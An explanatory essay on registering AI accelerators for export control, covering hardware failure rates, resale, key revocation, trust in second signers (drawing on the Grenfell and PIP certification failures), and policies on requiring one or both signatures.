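Spare accelerators deserve more suspicion than their number alone would justify. An accelerator can't answer a challenge while it sits on a shelf, so a correctly labeled box is again enough to satisfy a hurried inspector. In the Super Micro case, the replica servers were allegedly kept in a warehouse, where an inspector wouldn't expect servers to be running.

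### How many updates the example shipment needs

The amount of updating work depends on how often accelerators fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, from a 2025 study of a university supercomputer. At that rate, 1,000 accelerators would need four or five replacements a year. Each replacement needs a delta for the server, a change to the old accelerator's entry and an entry for the new one, so the register would get about 14 updates a year, which one clerk could handle in a few hours.

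The true figure could be much higher, because failure rates depend on the chips and on how hard the operator uses them. Meta reported that, in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, faulty accelerators caused 148 interruptions and their memory caused another 72. If every interruption had led to a replacement, the rate would have been about 9% a year, or 90 replacements in the example shipment. Restarting the accelerator probably solved many of these problems, so 9% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

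The number of new keys also depends on the repair contract. If the chipmaker exchanges the whole board of eight accelerators whenever one fails, even the lower rate means 36 new keys a year. If the component list includes drives, replacing them requires further deltas, which would add five a year for the shipment's 500 drives at an assumed annual failure rate of 1%. A registry that counts only accelerators can ignore the drive deltas.

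At the lower failure rate, skipping the updates would cause few mismatches in the first year. After five years, the register would list about 22 accelerators that are no longer in the hall, and the hall would contain about 22 that aren't in the register. The mismatches would affect around 21 of the 125 servers, and an inspector who opened ten servers at random would have an 85% chance of finding at least one mismatch. At the higher rate, about half the servers would have a mismatch after a single year.

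By then the register has lost most of its use against theft. If the operator secretly sells ten accelerators and replaces them with older ones, the ten mismatches look like all the others, and the operator can plausibly say it forgot to report a repair. Honest operators, meanwhile, have to explain every old repair from memory.

A monthly roll call would keep the errors from piling up. The registry would challenge each accelerator over the network and ask the operator about any difference from its records while the technician still remembers the job. The roll call can't replace visits, because the operator could still relay the answers, but it would limit how long a missing accelerator can go unexplained.

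### Resale, re-export and scrapping

A sale doesn't change what is in the server, so the platform certificate stays the same and only the owner and address in the register change. The register should show the seller as responsible until the buyer has confirmed the sale and the accelerators have responded to a nonce at their new address. This gives the seller a reason to chase a slow buyer. The same rule covers partial sales, such as when a dealer buys 125 servers and sells the accelerators separately to 40 customers.

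A re-exported machine moves from one country's registry to another's, or to a country that has none. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that the American licence requirement for advanced chips covers re-export to China and Hong Kong as well as direct export, so a country that imports such chips is under some pressure to know when they leave again. Before departure, customs could challenge the accelerators, mark them as "in transit" and send the list of keys to the destination. It would close the entries only when officials there confirm that accelerators with the same keys have responded to a challenge. If no confirmation comes within, say, 30 days, customs knows which accelerators to ask about and who shipped them.

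If the destination has no registry, the exporting country could ask the buyer to run a remote challenge, using landmarks to check the machine's rough location. Otherwise the entry has to stay marked as "exported, not confirmed", which is more informative than deleting it.

Falsely reporting an accelerator as scrapped is the easiest way to remove it from the register. An operator reports that accelerator 0640 has failed and gone to a recycler, then sells it abroad. If an accelerator still works, the register can require it to answer a final challenge before a witness watches it being shredded. A dead accelerator can't answer a challenge, so the witness can identify it only by its label. Returning dead accelerators to the chipmaker would be better, because the chipmaker may be able to identify the chips with its own equipment.

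Officials can also check how many failures an operator reports. If 0.45% of accelerators fail each year, an operator with 1,000 of them has less than a 2% chance of ten or more failures in a year, so a report of 30 would justify a visit. If the rate is 9%, 30 would be surprisingly few. A registry should therefore work out the rate for each model from its own entries before it accuses anyone. If a scrapped accelerator's key is later used to answer a challenge, the entry names the company that signed the false report.

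### Revoking a key without losing the accelerator

An accelerator's key can become unreliable even if the accelerator never moves. The chipmaker may withdraw certificates after learning that someone copied the secrets of particular chips, or after finding a flaw in a whole chip model. If a registry deleted the affected entries, it would no longer track accelerators that can still train AI models.

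It would be better to keep the entry and mark the key as suspect. Inspectors then visit the accelerator, compare its label, seal and, if they have one, silicon fingerprint with the entry, and run a demanding computation on it. They can also certify a new key during the visit if the chip lets outsiders do so. Otherwise, inspectors have to rely on physical checks from then on.

If a chipmaker withdraws a certificate higher up the chain, thousands of accelerators can fail their checks at once. An operator's verifier should therefore report "known key, withdrawn certificate" separately from "unknown key", so that the operator can distinguish registered accelerators that need new certificates from accelerators it may never have registered.

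An inspector who works offline from last month's copy of the register will accept an accelerator that its owner reported as exported two weeks ago. Each copy should include the date the registry signed it, and the inspector should repeat the lookups after returning to the office.

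## How far to trust the second signer

Suppose a registry holds an inspection firm's signed statement that accelerator 0640 was in the 37th server on 3 March. An official who reads it in September didn't see the server that day, so they have to decide how far to rely on the firm.

### Questions for a second signer

The official can put the same questions to a server maker, an importer, a private firm or a customs office:

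- What did you see yourself?
- Who chose you, and who pays you?
- Who can punish you for a false statement?
- How do you guard your signing key?
- Do you share staff, tools or data with the chipmaker?

The signer should be able to back up its answer about what it saw. A signer that challenged accelerator 0640 can show the nonce it sent and the accelerator's signed reply, which it couldn't do if it had copied the importer's manifest. The official should choose which accelerator to ask about, because a signer would naturally choose one that it had examined.

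The best evidence on how payment affects inspectors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool and had an independent agency repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the main comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, an importer that hires its own inspection firm and an exporter that picks its own laboratory under the US chip rule both recreate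 the old system.

Punishment works only if the signer has something to lose. A testing company with thousands of clients would suffer if it lost its accreditation, but an importer might be a shell company with no assets, which its owners could close the day after it signed. The official should ask what happened the last time the signer made a false statement, and be wary if nobody has ever checked its statements.

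The signer's key belongs in a hardware security module, and many modules log how often the key is used. If the log has 1,004 signatures and the registry has 1,000 statements, the signer has to explain the four extra signatures.

No signer can be completely independent of the chipmaker, because everyone needs the chipmaker's root certificate to check the chips. But an inspector can use its own checking software and run a physical test that doesn't depend on the chipmaker's records. The table shows what the official would probably learn from each kind of signer.

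| Question | Server maker | Importer | Private inspection firm | Customs office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it saw | The assembly | The crates, and the servers if its staff unpack them | Whatever the client hired it to examine | The servers its officers open |
| Who pays | The buyer | The buyer | Usually the importer | The state |
| Who can punish it | Courts, customers, export-control agencies | The same, if it has assets | Its accreditor, courts, other clients | Its own government |
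| Likely link to the chipmaker | Test tools, parts data, and its need for more chips | Delivery papers | Checking software | Checking service |

When accelerators are scarce, the chipmaker decides who gets them, so a server maker that finds a bad batch has a reason to complain privately and sign anyway.

### Certifiers before the Grenfell Tower fire

In June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry examined how makers of combustible insulation and cladding had obtained favourable certificates and test reports. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) certified building products, and Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building inspectors, issued its own certificates. The Building Research Establishment (BRE) ran fire tests, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checked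 the certifiers and laboratories.

LABC acted as a second signer, but it added little. Hereford Voice reproduces a passage of the inquiry's report about an assessor who agreed to do work for LABC partly because he knew there would be a second check. The man who did such second checks told the inquiry he would probably not have looked beyond the BBA's certificate. The inquiry thought this evidence supported the assessor's understanding that LABC relied completely on BBA certificates. A buyer who saw approvals from both bodies could easily have counted the BBA's opinion twice.

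The BBA could be misled too. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that from at least 2009, the insulation maker Celotex tested several times a day how well its boards conducted heat, and kept the most favourable result. It hid this from the BBA, which was auditing it. In 2012 Celotex also changed an ingredient in one of its products without telling the BBA, although the BBA had expressly asked to be told of such changes. An AI inspector faces a similar problem if the operator chooses which servers to show it, or installs new firmware after a performance test.

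BRE staff were liable to be drawn into relationships with clients that undermined their independence. The Construction Index quotes the inquiry's conclusion that shortcomings in BRE's systems let Celotex test materials that differed from those described in the report. Money may have influenced LABC. According to Housing Today's *LABC failed to correct ‘misleading’ Kingspan insulation certificate, Grenfell Inquiry hears*, the inquiry heard that LABC ignored repeated warnings about a certificate for a combustible product while it was seeking a sponsorship deal with the manufacturer.

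UKAS was supposed to catch such failings. Between 2008 and 2016 its staff watched BRE carry out only one of the large fire tests on which high-rise approvals could depend. The inquiry concluded that UKAS had relied on the honesty of the bodies it accredited. UKAS also had few powers, because accreditation was voluntary and its strongest sanction was to suspend or withdraw accreditation. Even after the fire, in 2021, UKAS replaced a critical report on BRE with a milder one when BRE objected, without consulting the assessor who had written the original. It later withdrew the milder version too.

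### What the UK changed afterwards

The government banned combustible materials on high-rise residential buildings in 2018 and on high-rise hotels and hostels in 2022. It set up a national regulator for construction products in 2021. The certifiers themselves have changed more slowly. MHCLG's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026), from the housing ministry, sets out what the government still intends to do:

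- Every UK certifier and test house for construction products will need a licence from the regulator, which will be able to restrict or withdraw it.
- Licence holders will have to act impartially, declare conflicts of interest and report suspected breaches of the law.
- UKAS will be expected to make more unannounced and randomly chosen inspections.
- The regulator will be able to assess and certify a product itself where it has specific safety concerns.

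The inquiry had wanted the regulator to issue certificates routinely. The government accepted this only in principle and kept private certifiers, despite opposition from some community groups and housing associations. Manufacturers will presumably keep choosing and paying certifiers, since the ministry found mixed views on how to end that relationship. A country that plans to accredit private chip inspectors could avoid this problem by assigning and paying them centrally before an industry grows up around inspectors whom manufacturers choose and pay.

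### Both signatures or either one

The choice between requiring both signatures and accepting either, which mattered for stolen signing keys, also matters when signers make mistakes. Suppose a counterfeit has a 1% chance of getting the chipmaker's signature, for instance because of a mistake in the factory's records, and a 2% chance of getting the second signer's. If the errors are independent, a counterfeit gets both signatures with a probability of

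0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

Now suppose that a shared cause makes both signers fail for 0.5% of counterfeits. The second signer might use the chipmaker's faulty software, or both might be checking keys that a thief extracted from genuine chips. The overall error rates are still 1% and 2%, so the chipmaker has other errors in 0.5% of cases and the second signer in 1.5%. If these other errors are independent, they rarely coincide, and the joint rate is

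0.005 + (0.005 × 0.015) / 0.995 ≈ 0.0051, or 0.51%.

This is about 25 times the rate for independent errors. The table shows how many counterfeits the verifier would accept out of 10,000.

| Policy | Independent errors | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's signature alone | 100 | 100 |
| Both signatures required | 2 | 51 |
| Either signature accepted | 298 | 249 |

If the signers' errors are independent, the second signer stops 98% of the counterfeits that got past the chipmaker. With the shared cause, it stops only about half, even though its own error rate is the same. Eliminating all its other errors would reduce the number of counterfeits the verifier accepts only from 51 to 50, while halving the shared cause would reduce it to about 26. So it's better to spend money on separate software and a physical test than on repeating the same check more thoroughly.

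A verifier that requires both signatures will reject more genuine accelerators. Suppose 0.5% of genuine accelerators fail the chipmaker's check, perhaps because of a withdrawn certificate, and 3% lack a valid second endorsement because somebody lost a file or missed a renewal. If these problems are independent, a verifier that requires both signatures would reject about 35 of the 1,000 accelerators in the example shipment. One that accepts either would reject about one genuine accelerator in 6,700.

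An operator that fears tampered hardware should therefore require both signatures, and examine the 35 before discarding them. An official counting accelerators should keep the 35 in the total, record them as "genuine, no second endorsement" and ask the operator why. Accepting either signature makes sense mainly when wrongly rejecting hardware would cause serious problems and accepting a counterfeit would do little harm, such as when an operator replaces a failed part overnight and can complete the checks in the morning.

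These figures assume that errors are accidental, but a smuggler can look for the weakest signer. If ten accredited firms each wrongly pass 2% of counterfeits, independently, a smuggler who takes the same counterfeit to all ten has an 18% chance of getting at least one signature. The registry can prevent this if every firm has to report failed inspections and the verifier lets a failure outweigh a later pass.

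### The case against second endorsements

The earlier estimate of eight days for the example shipment assumed that four benches were free when the servers arrived. Countries often lack testing capacity. MHCLG reports that some construction products in the UK must pass an assessment that no domestic body can carry out, and that waits for others are "unacceptably high". If the servers waited six weeks for a bench, the owner would lose about $575,000 (at 10% a year on accelerators worth $50 million) and six weeks of use from chips that last only a few years.

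A second signature can make the other signers less careful, as happened with LABC's assessor. Suppose the chipmaker relaxes because inspectors will look again, and its error rate rises from 1% to 5%. If the inspectors also trust the chipmaker's certificates, the verifier accepts 5% of counterfeits, five times as many as before the second signature.

The signers also have their own interests. A server maker earns money on each sale, and a co-founder of one is among the accused in the 2026 diversion case. An inspector is cheaper to corrupt than a chipmaker. A bribe of 1% of the shipment's value would be $500,000, many years' pay for a customs officer in most countries. A bribed inspector may do more damage than no inspector, because the signed statement gives smuggled accelerators a clean history.

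If verifiers require both signatures, a government that controls one of them has power over the hardware. It could delay endorsing a foreign company's servers during a trade dispute, or revoke its endorsements of servers in a data centre whose owner had criticised it. The servers would still run, but customers who insisted on both signatures would refuse to use them.

An inspection also puts the hardware in the hands of people the buyer didn't choose. In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010 describing how the agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign targets. Staff took it to a secret location, installed devices that gave the agency access to the targets' networks, repacked it and sent it on. More recently, US authorities secretly put location trackers in selected shipments under investigation, according to a Reuters report relayed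 by Fortune (2025). The shipments included Dell and Super Micro AI servers, and the trackers were sometimes inside the servers, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). People in the supply chain told Reuters that they didn't know who had installed the trackers or where on the route, as Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports. A location tracker is far less dangerous than a device that alters the server, but whoever can install one could also install the other, and a customs warehouse that opens every AI server would be a convenient place to do it.

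### What can answer these objections

**The owner is present.** The owner's staff can unpack the server, connect the inspectors' cable, film the inspection and reseal the lid. They can also request signed firmware measurements from the server before and after the inspection, using their own nonce, and compare the results. This would make tampering much harder, although a small added part that doesn't change the firmware might escape notice. The NSA's interceptions and the trackers didn't require an official inspection stop, so abolishing inspections wouldn't keep governments away from the hardware. But a routine stop would make access easier, which is a good reason to inspect at the data centre if the owner distrusts the importing country. An owner who is present could also offer bribes, so at least two inspectors should attend.

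**Published logs.** The inspectorate can enter a hash of every statement and every revocation in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Website certificates are already logged in much this way. The log's software combines the hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash remains, which the log's operator signs. Anyone can later check that a new version of the log still contains all the old entries. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular statement, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If verifiers reject statements that aren't in the log, a thief with the signing key can't use it without leaving a record, and an inspector can't backdate a statement. The log doesn't show whether an inspector told the truth, however. To protect owners, the inspectorate can add a random number to each statement before hashing it, so outsiders can't test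 guesses about its contents.

**Rotation.** The inspectorate can draw inspectors by lot shortly before each visit, so that an importer doesn't know whom to bribe and staff don't become friendly with one client, as they did at BRE. The Gujarat experiment also relied on random assignment. Rotation would achieve less in a country with only two inspection firms, which could agree to overlook each other's failures.

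**Liability.** Inspectors have more reason to be careful if they must pay for careless signatures. In a comparable French case, TÜV, a German testing group, had certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which fraudulently made breast implants from silicone that wasn't medical grade. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the court overturned a ruling in TÜV's favour. Once there is evidence that a product may not comply, the certifier should inspect the product, check the maker's purchases of raw material and visit unannounced. A similar rule for AI servers would oblige an inspection firm to open both machines if the same accelerator number appeared in two of them. Liability is slow, though. The fraud came to light in 2010, about eight years before the Supreme Court's decision. Customs offices may also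 be immune from such claims.

**Re-inspection by another body.** After the PIP fraud, EU countries and the European Commission began to assess certifiers jointly. They carried out 25 voluntary assessments in 23 countries between January 2013 and November 2014, and a 2013 regulation then made joint assessments mandatory. The Commission found them useful, but it was judging its own scheme. For AI servers, another body could reopen a random tenth of each shipment. If a bribed inspector falsely signs for five of the 125 servers in a shipment and the other body reopens 12, it has a 40% chance of picking at least one of the five. If the inspector does the same with five shipments, the chance of getting caught rises to 92%. The other body has to choose the servers itself and keep its choice secret until the inspector has signed.

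None of these measures stops a government from refusing to sign. Officials can limit the damage by wording the endorsement as a dated observation, such as "this key answered in this server on 3 March", instead of a permission to use the server. A government can withdraw a permission without explanation, but to withdraw an observation it would have to claim that its own inspectors had been wrong. Verifiers abroad could also accept an endorsement from another country's inspection body when the local one refuses without giving a reason. An operator inside the country would not have this option if the law required the local signature.
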